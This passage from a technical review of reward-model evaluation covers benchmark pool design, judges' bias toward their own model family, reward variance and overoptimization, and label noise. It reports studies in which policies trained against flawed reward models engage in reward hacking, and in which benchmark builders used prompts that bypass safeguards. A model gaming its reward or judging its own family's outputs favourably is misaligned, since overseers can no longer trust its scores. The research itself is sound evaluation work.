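A stronger model may show what the policy will produce once it has improved. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that a reward model's accuracy matters most on the best responses, which are rare in samples from the initial policy. If a reward model's scores for the initial policy's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then at β = 0.1 the reward-tilted distribution is only 1.3 nats from the initial policy, but 63% of its responses come from the top-scoring tenth. Zhang, Wang and colleagues calculate that a reward model that ranks the best 10% correctly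 and misjudges the rest comes close to the best achievable win rate at moderate KL.

Zhang and colleagues used responses from stronger models to write rubrics, or lists of criteria for scoring a response. On general prompts, policies trained with rubrics based on a pair of responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro had a win rate of 36.8%, compared with 33.5% for pairs from the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Using four pairs from a varied set of strong models raised the win rate to 39.7%. These results concern building a reward, not testing one, but they suggest that strong responses contain useful information about quality. The team warns that an ordinary reward model trained on such responses may learn superficial features of the stronger model's writing. A test that uses these responses may also reward those features.

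A pool borrowed from another model family lacks the policy's own way of writing. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured how well models from four open families predicted one another's responses. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for text from the same family and −1.38 for text from the others. Over 100 tokens, this gap adds up to 69 nats, far too much for importance weights to correct. The policies in Wang and colleagues' training runs moved at most 0.11 nats per token further than a control run. The figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a change of family can alter text more than training does.

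Responses from other model families also lack the policy's typical mistakes. A small policy may drop a minus sign halfway through a solution, while a larger model sets up the wrong equation. A reward model that always detects the wrong equation could still miss every dropped minus sign.

The most serious omission from a pool drawn from other model families is responses optimized against the candidate reward model. Like checkpoints from another run, other families' responses can reveal biases that many reward models share, but they exploit the candidate's particular weaknesses only by chance.

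### How benchmarks build their pools

The easiest way to build a labelled pair is to take the better response from a strong model and the worse one from a weak model. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) object in *RM-Bench* that a reward model can then do well by recognizing the strong model's style. In pairs that *OTROPE* (2026) assembled from RewardBench 2 data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's response was the better one 84.3% of the time, so a rule that always chose Claude's response would reach that accuracy without considering what the responses say.

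RM-Bench instead takes both responses from GPT-4o in most cases. In one example, the correct response says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". A reward model gave them 4.48 and 4.47, and gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong response. The benchmark includes every response in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. When the wrong response had the more elaborate style, a leading reward model was right only 46.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* also keeps differences other than correctness small, and compares one right solution with many wrong ones.

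The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) recommends taking wrong answers from several models, so that one model's peculiarities don't dominate. An evaluator can do this with same-source pairs by taking both responses in each pair from one model and using different models across the pool.

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, with responses from 20 models and some written by people. About 70% of the prompts come from previously unreleased conversations between users and chatbots, so few reward models will have been trained on them. In five of the six domains, the reward model has to give its highest score to the one right response out of four, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The overall score is the average over the six domains.

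| Domain | Prompts | What makes a response wrong | Where the wrong responses come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors | Ordinary sampling, or instructions to make subtle errors |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Breaking a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | Ordinary sampling |
| Math | 183 | Wrong answer | Ordinary sampling |
| Safety | 450 | Mishandling a potentially harmful request | Ordinary sampling, or instructions that bypass safeguards |
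| Focus | 495 | Answering a slightly different question | Altered versions of the prompt |
| Ties | 102 | Wrong answer to a question with several right ones | Manual writing, with help from AI models |

In the Ties domain, one task is to name a color of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every correct color above every wrong one and give the correct colors similar scores.

Many of the wrong responses were produced deliberately. In the Safety domain, recent models handled the requests so well that Malik and colleagues also needed models with weak safeguards and prompts that bypassed other models' safeguards. Deliberate errors can make a test too easy, so a pool with many of them may overstate a reward model's accuracy on the mistakes that a policy makes by itself. When the team compared versions of the Factuality domain, reward models did worst on the version where every wrong response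 came from ordinary sampling.

The team also compared four responses from a single model with four drawn at random from the whole pool. For factual questions, this made no clear difference to difficulty, and reward models' scores on the different versions had correlations above 0.85. Style may therefore give away less in this domain than Liu and colleagues feared, although a high correlation across many reward models could hide a shift that affects only one family. For precise instruction following, the team always took all four responses from one model, because in a mixed set a well-written response that broke the rule might be better than a poor one that followed it.

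Pools like this also become outdated. The newest of the 20 models date from late 2024, so the pool no longer contains responses from a model stronger than a leading policy being trained at the end of 2026.

### Testing the benchmark against actual use

Malik and colleagues checked whether the benchmark predicts how useful a reward model is in practice. They first tried best-of-16 sampling with Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model trained with supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning. Each of 113 reward models chose among the same 16 responses to each prompt, on tasks that included mathematics, coding and factual questions. The correlation between the benchmark score and the average result was 0.87.

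This is good evidence that borrowed responses can show which reward models choose well among an initial policy's own responses. But the pool included responses from later versions of Tulu 3, so it did not come entirely from other model families. The 113 reward models also ranged widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The result comes from one fairly weak policy. The team tried stronger ones, but so many of the 16 responses from each were right that the choice of reward model made less difference.

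In the second test, the team used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to train Tulu 3 8B SFT against 17 reward models. They measured the resulting policies on nine tasks, on which the initial policy averaged 54.1.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu 3, prompts matching the PPO run | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
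| The same, but deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu 3, other training prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

Among the matched reward models, the benchmark separated only the weak ones, which the team had made by reversing preference labels, from the rest. Among the nine good ones, a 19-point difference in benchmark score made almost no difference to the trained policy. The correlation within this group is slightly negative, about −0.26, but nine results in such a narrow range can't establish a trend. The best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.6.

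The reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores but barely improved the policy. Those built on Tulu 3 but trained only on a different set of prompts improved it somewhat more, but less than the nine good matched models.

Each PPO result is for the best checkpoint across several training settings. A policy that peaked early and then collapsed would still score well, so the experiment provides little evidence about which reward models stay reliable late in a run.

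### When the reward model comes from another lineage

In the PPO experiments, Malik and colleagues varied how they built the reward models but kept the benchmark's responses the same. Their results therefore bear on the mismatch that arises when a reward model is built on a different language model from the policy, and don't show whether responses borrowed from other families mislead evaluators. Testing that requires holding the reward models fixed and changing the source of the responses, as *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) does.

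The best-of-16 results are evidence against blaming the borrowed pool. The reward models in that test scored the initial policy's own responses, and the three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct still had the best results of the 17. An evaluator who sampled the initial policy would probably have picked the same reward models and been equally disappointed. Those three also ranked at or near the top of other benchmarks, including RM-Bench, which pairs responses from the same source.

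The problem therefore appeared only when the policy trained against the scores. The reward models may have overrated responses that are rare among 16 samples, or their scores may have been too close together to guide training well. Lowering the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.0325 did not remove the gap, so a poorly chosen KL penalty is a less likely explanation.

"Another lineage" also has a narrow meaning here, since Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT both started from the same pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, and differ only in their later training. Because combining different tokenizers (the components that split text into tokens) is complicated to implement, the team limited the PPO runs to reward models with the policy's tokenizer and included none built on Qwen or Gemma. The finding is based on one policy and three reward models from a closely related lineage.

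The language model a reward model is built on can affect how it scores answers, which might explain part of the gap. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma score single-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Those built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and those built on Gemma to words about love and relationships. The difference was already present in the underlying language models, and it persisted when the team trained reward models on identical data. But the study used single-word answers, and it doesn't show that inherited value biases made the PPO runs fail.

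A mismatch between the reward model's family and the policy's doesn't always hurt. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter reward model built on InternLM 2.5. Training against it raised the average score over 20 benchmarks by 6.7 points for an InternLM policy, 9.0 for a Llama policy and about 6 for each of two Qwen policies. A reward model built on Llama improved the Llama policy by only 1.9 points.

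This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of lineage, because the InternLM-based reward model also saw a reference answer to each prompt, and the reward models differed in size and training data. Results from two older InternLM reward models, which saw no reference answers, fit the lineage explanation slightly better. They improved the InternLM policy by 1.3 and 1.6 points, while the changes for the other policies ranged from −0.2 to 1.2. A developer can reasonably treat a mismatch as a risk to check in a short pilot run rather than a reason to reject the reward model.

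### Family preference in a mixed pool

Language models that act as judges often favor responses from their own family. This bias is hard to measure because a strong family's responses may actually be better. To account for this, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores for its own responses with gold judgments. Awuni and colleagues instead keep the responses fixed and test whether a judge from the same family supports them more often than other judges do.

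Their study covered 9,312 judgments across Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. A naive comparison made Qwen look heavily biased toward its own responses and Yi unbiased, because Qwen's responses were the best and Yi's the worst. With the responses held fixed, all four families received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from their own judges. Controlling for human verdicts on a subset of the pairs did not weaken the effect. Much of it may come from familiarity, since controlling for how predictable each judge found the text reduced the estimated effect by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the bias, because predictable text may also be better in ways the judge values.

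Newer models show a similar tendency. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 medical questions and rank all eight answers to each. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. This gap ranged from 0.32 to 2.94 across judges, and the average fell by only 0.09 when judges could see which model had written each answer. The average gap was 1.27 for answers from the judge's model family, but that includes the judge's own answers, so it isn't separate evidence of family preference. The baseline is the other judges' rankings rather than physicians' rankings, because the physicians' review was incomplete.

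Other results are less uniform. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used human scores to control for quality and found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own responses and those of other models in their families. Two older Claude models showed almost no preference for their own responses, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own. *CAREBench* (2026) found modest leniency toward the judge's own family in a child-safety test. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favored their families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, while a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own family. An evaluator should therefore measure each judge's preference rather than assume a standard correction.

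Malik and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about reward models. They compared how reward models ranked eight language models' responses to 977 prompts. The reward models slightly favored responses from the language model they were built on or from its close relatives. Reward models trained on Tulu 3's preference data also ranked Tulu's responses higher than reward models trained on other data did.

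Even a slight preference for responses from a reward model's own family can distort a comparison. Suppose two equally good reward models, one built on Llama and one on Qwen, each rank 75% of pairs correctly when neither response comes from their own family. Suppose also that being from the reward model's own family multiplies a response's odds of winning by 1.35, roughly the effect that Awuni and colleagues found for judges. If every pair contains one Llama and one Qwen response, and the Llama response is the right one in 80% of pairs, the Llama-based reward model will score 78.0% and the Qwen-based one 71.2%, a gap of almost seven points that comes entirely from the pool.

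If each family supplies the right response in half the pairs, both reward models score 74.6%. Taking both responses in a pair from the same model is better still, because a constant bonus for one family then raises both scores equally and cancels out. When this isn't possible, the evaluator can report accuracy separately for each combination of sources.

Judges that supply labels can bias the pool in the same way. Awuni and colleagues found that adding a judge from one candidate's family changed 18.5% of outcomes relative to a balanced panel. In RewardBench 2's Factuality domain, GPT-4o and a Claude model supplied the labels, and some of the responses came from the same two families. Requiring the two judges to agree should remove many errors caused by only one family's preference, but not errors that both judges share.

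If a reward model gives every response from one model family the same bonus, the bonus has no effect during reinforcement learning, because all the responses come from one policy. The preference matters if the policy can get more reward by shifting toward the favored family's style. An evaluator can check for this by having the policy rewrite some of its own responses in that style, without changing their content, and seeing whether the scores rise.

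## How the choice of pool changes measured accuracy

In the three-response example, selecting responses by reward lowered a reward model's measured accuracy from 96% to 29%, because the selected pool contained many padded responses that the model scored too highly. Accuracy can also differ by 10 or 20 points between pools that contain no exploits. Changing the pool sometimes lowers every candidate reward model's accuracy by about the same amount, which leaves their ranking unchanged, but in other cases it nearly reverses the ranking and changes which candidate scores highest.

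### Similar responses are harder to rank

Imagine a reward model whose only fault is random noise. Its score for each response is the gold reward plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions, with standard deviations σ_gold and σ_noise. For two random responses to a prompt,

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ = σ_gold / √(σ_gold² + σ_noise²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the gold reward and the reward model's score. The formula comes from the standard result that two jointly normal variables with mean zero and correlation ρ have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. The two variables are the difference in gold reward between the two responses and the difference in their scores.

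If the noise in the reward model's scores has a standard deviation of 1, accuracy is 85% when the gold rewards have a standard deviation of 2, 75% when theirs is 1, and 65% when theirs is 0.5. Accuracy falls because the responses' gold rewards are closer together, so the same noise reverses their order more often.

Responses from one policy are usually more alike than responses from many models, because a mixed pool adds the differences between models to the differences within each. Suppose that each model's responses to a prompt have a standard deviation of 0.5 in gold reward, and that the models' averages have a standard deviation of 0.87. The variances add up to 1 (0.25 + 0.75), so with the same noise in the reward model's scores, accuracy is 75% on pairs from different models but 65% on pairs from the same model. A developer who saw this drop might wrongly conclude that the reward model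 scores responses in the policy's style less accurately.

As with checkpoints, comparing pairs with equal gaps in gold reward separates the two explanations. With noise of 1, a response that is better by 1 gets the higher score 76% of the time in any pool. If accuracy at equal gaps still differs between pools, the reward model's errors depend on the source of the responses.

A narrow pool also makes it harder to tell reward models apart. When the standard deviation of the gold rewards is 0.5 rather than 2, an evaluator needs about 2.6 times as many labelled pairs to distinguish a reward model with a noise level of 1 from one with a noise level of 1.5.

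Xueru Wen and colleagues derive the same relationship as an integral in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* and use it to predict overoptimization. Under these assumptions, a policy that gains one point of proxy reward gains ρ² points of gold reward. At an accuracy of 75%, ρ² is 0.5, so half of the apparent improvement is real. But when they tested this with best-of-n, some results were far from the predicted curve, and reward models with similar accuracy overoptimized very differently. With one choice of gold reward, the gold score hardly fell as selection got stronger, while with another it fell for nearly every proxy. The errors of real reward models evidently aren't just independent noise.

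### Reward models trained on different sources

Razin and colleagues tested how accuracy depends on where a reward model's training responses came from. Their initial policy was a supervised fine-tuned version of Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. They took prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that includes responses from many other models. They used 80% of the prompts to train reward models and the rest to train policies. Another reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the gold reward.

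The researchers trained five reward models identically, except that the share of prompts with response pairs from the initial policy ranged from 0% to 100%. The other prompts kept their UltraFeedback responses. They also built an artificial reward model that ranked every response as the gold reward did but gave scores much closer together.

| Reward model | Accuracy on the initial policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | Reward variance |
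|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the initial policy's responses | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| Perfect ranking, scores close together | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |
| Gold reward itself | 100% | 100% | 0.256 |

The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback responses was 17.5 points less accurate on the initial policy's responses. The one trained only on the initial policy's responses was 3 points more accurate on them. The two pools rank the five trained models in almost opposite orders, with a rank correlation of −0.9. (A rank correlation is 1 when two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.)

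The policy's responses are similar to each other, which probably explains part of the difference in accuracy between the pools. The reward model trained only on these responses reached 66.0% accuracy on them, while the one trained only on UltraFeedback reached 76.2% on UltraFeedback. The arcsine formula predicts this difference if the noise is equal and gold rewards vary about twice as much within UltraFeedback pairs as within pairs of the policy's responses. But independent noise can't reverse the ranking of two reward models from one pool to another, because the less noisy model is more accurate in every pool.

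Training on a mixture of sources avoided most of the loss of accuracy. When a quarter of the prompts used UltraFeedback's responses instead of the initial policy's, accuracy rose by 10.2 points on UltraFeedback and fell by only 0.4 points on the initial policy's responses.

The team then trained policies against each reward model, with three runs each. They report rank correlations for the gain in gold reward after one pass through the prompts, and only one order of the six models fits them. In that order, the 50% reward model produced the largest gain, followed by the 75%, 100%, 25%, artificial and 0% models. Among the five trained reward models, the gain therefore has a rank correlation of 0.6 with accuracy on the initial policy's responses and −0.3 with accuracy on UltraFeedback.

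Five reward models are too few for precise correlations, but the two pools clearly differed on the worst model. Ranking by accuracy on the UltraFeedback pool put the 0% model first, while ranking by accuracy on the initial policy's responses correctly put it last. Neither ranking put the 50% model first. Razin and colleagues also found that reward models with high accuracy on UltraFeedback but low accuracy on the policy's responses tended to cause reward hacking. They found similar results with a smaller policy and with a different gold reward.

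### Reward variance

The last column of the table measures how far apart a reward model's scores are. For a policy π and a prompt x, the reward variance is

Var(r) = E over y ∼ π of (r(x, y) − r̄(x))²

where r̄(x) is the average score of the policy's responses to the prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two random responses. Because doubling every score quadruples the variance, Razin and colleagues put all the reward models on the same scale before comparing them.

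Across the six reward models, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in gold reward after one pass, and 0.98 with the gain in proxy reward. Accuracy was negatively correlated with the gain in gold reward, at −0.28 when measured on the initial policy's responses and −0.51 when measured on UltraFeedback. The average of reward variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain in gold reward, at 0.94.

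These figures exaggerate the case against accuracy, because the artificial reward model combines perfect accuracy with very low variance. The other five reward models rank in the same order by reward variance as by accuracy on the initial policy's responses, so they can't show which matters more.

The team also proves that the weak signal from nearly equal scores slows training. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the average reward variance under the initial policy. If V is eight times smaller, this minimum time doubles. Multiplying all the scores by a constant also amplifies the noise in the estimated direction of each update, so it is not an easy fix, and it did not change the results in preliminary experiments.

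Low variance can slow training even on the gold reward. In the table, the gold reward has lower variance than all five trained reward models, and during the first couple of passes, training on a proxy raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. With longer training, the policies trained on proxies leveled off sooner, and their gold reward sometimes fell.

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. Razin and colleagues use this to prove that the better reward model depends on the initial policy. Suppose two responses are both excellent. Reward model A gives the first a high score and everything else the same low score, while reward model B does this for the second. A policy that almost never produces the second response gets nearly identical scores from B, so it learns almost nothing from B but learns quickly from A. For a policy that almost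 never produces the first response, B is the better choice. The proof holds even when both policies start with the same average gold reward, so the result doesn't depend on one policy being better than the other.

The team tested this with four public reward models and several policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. The reward model that produced the largest gain in gold reward differed from policy to policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy and raised the proxy reward most, but it was inaccurate, so the gold reward did not rise by a similar amount. The most accurate reward model did not always produce the largest gain in gold reward either, whether the team measured accuracy on the policy's responses or on others.

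An evaluator needs only scores, not labels, to calculate reward variance, but the responses must come from the policy that the developer will train. Someone who measures accuracy on responses from other model families should therefore also draw some unlabelled samples from the initial policy.

### When sampling the policy does not help

Wen and colleagues tested whether a pool sampled from the policy better predicts which reward models will train good policies. They built ten reward models on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model served once as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 combinations.

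They were interested in policy regret, which is the gold reward lost by optimizing the proxy instead of the gold reward. To estimate it, they calculated

(J(π_proxy) − J(π₀)) / (J(π_gold) − J(π₀))

where J is a policy's average gold reward, π₀ is the initial policy, and the other two policies result from optimizing the proxy and the gold reward with the same settings. If optimizing the gold reward gains 10 points and optimizing the proxy gains 7, the ratio is 0.7, and the developer has lost 30% of the possible gain.

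The initial policy was also Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The team optimized it with best-of-1,280 and with PPO without a KL penalty. They then measured each reward model's accuracy on the original responses in RewardBench, which predates RewardBench 2, and on new responses that four language models wrote to the same prompts. The table gives the rank correlation between accuracy and the ratio above.

| Source of the test responses | Best-of-n | PPO |
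|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (the policy itself) | 0.644 | 0.648 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.680 | 0.580 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.680 | 0.603 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.703 | 0.527 |
| Original RewardBench responses | 0.753 | 0.610 |

For PPO, the policy's own responses had the highest correlation, but their lead over the original benchmark was smaller than the standard deviation across resampled pools (0.047). For best-of-n, the policy's responses had the lowest correlation. On another measure, based on identifying the single best reward model, they ranked third of the five pools under both methods.

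The quality of the paired responses mattered more than their source. The team sorted the responses to each prompt by gold reward and built test pairs from different parts of the ranking. For best-of-n, accuracy best predicted the results on pairs of a middling response and a poor one. For PPO, the most predictive pairs had a high-quality response and a middling one. The team suggests that PPO changes the policy more than best-of-n does, so its later responses come from the top of the initial quality range. An evaluator who plans to use reinforcement learning should therefore include many pairs in which both responses are at least middling.

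The prompts also affected how well accuracy predicted the results. With best-of-n, results on mathematics correlated at 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics prompts, but at only 0.24 to 0.34 with accuracy on other categories. With PPO, they correlated less with accuracy on mathematics prompts (0.15) than with accuracy on safety prompts (0.31). PPO trains one policy on all the prompts, so errors in one category can affect the policy's behavior in another. As the team had GPT-4o rewrite a larger share of the test prompts, the predictions for PPO got steadily worse, while those for best-of-n worsened less.

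Increasing the number of responses per prompt from two to five slightly raised the correlation between accuracy and the results, from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-n and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. When the total number of responses was fixed, having more responses per prompt was generally better than having more prompts, though the advantage shrank as the pool grew. When the number of noisy pairwise comparisons by annotators was fixed, extra responses per prompt still helped for best-of-n but made no significant difference for PPO.

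A KL penalty can make training easier to predict. In a separate set of PPO runs, the rank correlation was 0.48 without a penalty and 0.67 with a coefficient of 0.05. But accuracy was worse at identifying the single best reward model with the penalty, so the higher correlation would not necessarily have helped a developer choose a better one.

### Level and ranking

These results are compatible with those of Razin and colleagues because a pool can change the level of accuracy without changing the ranking of reward models. The level matters if a developer has set a minimum. With a minimum of 70%, Razin and colleagues' 0% model would have passed on UltraFeedback and failed on the initial policy's responses. If the developer only needs to choose among candidates, a drop that affects all of them equally doesn't change the choice.

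Wen and colleagues' reward models were likely to rise and fall together. Randomly flipped labels create errors unrelated to which language model wrote a response, much like the independent noise in the arcsine formula. All ten reward models also started from the same language model and learned from the same prompts. One of the ten always supplied the gold reward, so any bias they all shared counted as correct.

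Their follow-up tests suggest that these conditions were favorable. Accuracy predicted best-of-n results much less well among reward models trained on different amounts of the data than among those built on language models of different sizes. They suspect that the reward models in the first group were too similar for accuracy to distinguish them.

Developers often compare reward models trained on different data, so Razin and colleagues' experiment is closer to practice. A borrowed pool may be good enough to rank versions of one reward model that differ only in label quality. When the training sources differ, an evaluator can label a small sample of responses from the initial policy and check whether it gives the same ranking as the borrowed pool.

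Accuracy on a reward model's own validation data is an especially poor guide to downstream results. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares language-model judges trained on responses from a weak Llama 3 model, the stronger Qwen3-8B, or the policy itself, Qwen3-1.7B. All the judges improved on validation data from their own source, but those trained on the other models' responses did not improve downstream results. Raychev and colleagues similarly report that, among checkpoints of a single judge, the most accurate on a fixed test was not the best to train against.

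Shang and colleagues tested accuracy on a more typical set of candidates. They trained four policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families against 13 existing reward models and averaged three runs for each combination. The rank correlation between accuracy and the gain in gold reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even though the test pairs came from the dataset used to train the policies. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the gains much less well.

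They also tried giving more weight to pairs that the policy was likely to produce, which did not consistently help. This result is weak evidence about pools that the policy has actually written, because the weights changed the pool very little. To keep the calculation stable, the team used the average probability per token instead of the probability of the whole response. Based on the log-probabilities that Awuni and colleagues measured, this average would give a pair from another model family a quarter of the weight of a pair from the policy's own family, while full probabilities would give it practically no weight.

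Studies disagree partly because they use different reward models. Including very bad ones makes almost any test look predictive, as the deliberately poor models did in RewardBench 2's PPO results.

### Errors among the best responses

Wen and colleagues' finding that PPO depends on the top of the quality range agrees with a theoretical result by Zhang and colleagues. They assume that the initial policy's gold rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the proxy uses the same range of scores but may give them to the wrong responses. Let g(u) be the gold reward of a response with proxy reward u. The average gold reward under the reward-tilted distribution is then

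∫₀¹ g(u) · e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1))

The KL divergence from the initial policy is the same for every such proxy. The factor e^(u/β) gives the top-scoring responses most of the weight.

In an invented example, two reward models correctly separate the better half of responses from the worse half, but A reverses the order within the better half and B reverses it within the worse half. Both rank 75% of random pairs from the initial policy correctly, but on pairs from the better half, A scores 0% and B scores 100%. At β = 0.1, a response from the tilted distribution beats one from the initial policy 60% of the time when A defines the tilt and 90% of the time when B does, which is almost as good as with a perfect reward model.

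Zhang and colleagues also measured how accuracy changes near the top of the quality range. They scored pairs of responses with rubrics that GPT-4.1 had written and refined, and counted how often the rubric scores matched GPT-4.1's direct preference. One set of pairs came from the initial policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, and the other from Qwen3-8B, a much better version of the same model.

| Responses used to refine the rubrics | Accuracy on the initial policy's pairs | Accuracy on the stronger model's pairs | Trained policy's win rate on general prompts |
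|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 40.3% | 31.3% |
| One pair from a good model | 67.9% | 42.2% | 33.5% |
| One pair from a great model | 66.7% | 45.8% | 36.8% |
| Four pairs from a great model | 68.9% | 49.2% | 38.7% |
| Four pairs from various great models | 69.8% | 47.9% | 39.7% |

Every set of rubrics was 20 to 26 points less accurate on the stronger model's responses. Some of this drop comes from ties, which the team counted as errors. Two excellent responses often satisfy all the same criteria and tie, so an accuracy below 50% does not mean that the rubrics scored the worse response higher.

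The team attributes the policies' improvement to the higher accuracy on the stronger model's pairs. Ranking the rubrics by accuracy doesn't settle this, because each pool puts just one neighboring pair of rubrics in the wrong order. With 1,000 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, larger than either reversal. The sizes of the gains support the team's explanation more clearly. From the first row to the last, accuracy rose by 7.6 points on the stronger model's pairs and by 3.6 on the initial policy's.

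Stronger responses are useful for testing, but they don't necessarily make good training data for an ordinary reward model. In the team's medical experiments, a reward model trained on the initial policy's responses led to a policy with a 26.8% win rate, compared with 22.4% when the responses came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Training on both sets of responses raised the win rate to 30.7%, but the score on a separate medical benchmark stayed the same. This fits the team's warning that such a reward model may learn superficial features.

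### Mixed pools and more comparisons

The broadest comparison of pool designs comes from Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*. They tested 14 reward models on mathematics problems with 16 pool designs and checked how well accuracy on each design predicted overoptimization.

To measure overoptimization, they sampled 1,024 responses to each of 500 problems from a policy. For each reward model, they selected the highest-scoring of n responses and fitted smooth curves to the proxy reward and the true accuracy as n increased. They then divided the area between the two curves by the area under the true accuracy curve, so zero means that the reward model tracked true accuracy perfectly. Each reward model has to score 512,000 responses, so they wanted a substitute that needs less computation.

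For some of the designs, the table gives r², the share of the variation in overoptimization explained by a straight-line fit to the test results. In the designs with several comparisons, a reward model is right only if it scores every correct solution above every wrong one.

| Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | r², MetaMATH-Mistral-7B policy | r², Llama-3-8B-Instruct policy |
|---|---|---|---|
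| One by a human | One from GPT-4 without preference training | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One from Gemma 2 27B | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One from Qwen 1.5 7B | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a random model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One GPT-4o solution in three styles | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Three from random models | 0.92 | 0.74 |
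| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from random models | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Three from random models | Three from random models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The first design, which copies the mathematics part of RewardBench, predicted almost nothing. Its human solutions average 219 tokens because people skip steps, while GPT-4o's rewrites of them average 407. GPT-4's wrong solutions are much longer than the human ones, so a reward model could do well or badly on this test just because of how it treats length.

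Results also varied heavily with the model the team picked when all the wrong solutions came from a single model, possibly because reward models differ in which models' mistakes they can detect. Selecting randomly from about a dozen models averages over these differences, and the results stayed consistent when the team repeated the selection. Presenting one solution in three styles added little variety and predicted poorly. By contrast, Malik and colleagues found that mixing sources made no clear difference for factual questions, but they measured difficulty and agreement between versions of the test, not overoptimization.

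The designs that predicted overoptimization best were not the best at predicting PPO results. One design had an r² close to 0.9 for overoptimization but 0.74 for PPO, while another had more than 0.83 for PPO. Kim and colleagues relate this to Goodhart's law and advise against designing a pool only to match overoptimization under best-of-n. The evidence for a real decline is weak, though, because they could run PPO with only nine or ten of the reward models, so a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

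In tests with nine reward models, the design with three correct and three wrong responses predicted best-of-16 results better than RewardBench and RM-Bench did, on both code and safety. On safety, its rank correlation with the results was above 0.6, while RM-Bench scores had a strong negative correlation with them.

None of the 16 designs used responses from the policy itself. The results therefore favor a mixed pool over responses from one borrowed model, but they don't show whether a mixed pool is better than the policy's own samples. The reward models also scored responses to the same 500 problems in the pool and in one of the two measures of the policies' performance. Wen and colleagues' rewriting experiment suggests that accuracy would predict PPO results less well with different prompts.

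## Labelling a pool and choosing the score to report

Kim and colleagues used mathematics problems, so they could check responses against an answer key. Most prompts have no answer key, so the evaluator has to get the gold reward from people or another model. Both make mistakes, and a labeller that shares a reward model's bias will make that reward model look better than it is. The choice of score matters too, because a good average can hide a type of response that the reward model usually gets wrong.

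### Human raters

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) states that human annotators typically agree on 60% to 75% of pairs. Suppose two raters agree on 75% and every disagreement comes from an independent mistake. Each rater is then wrong about 15% of the time. Measured against one rater's labels, a perfect reward model would appear 85% accurate, and one with a true accuracy of 80% would appear 71% accurate. The measured gap between any two reward models would be about 30% smaller than the real one. A majority vote of three such raters would cut the error rate from 15% to 6%.

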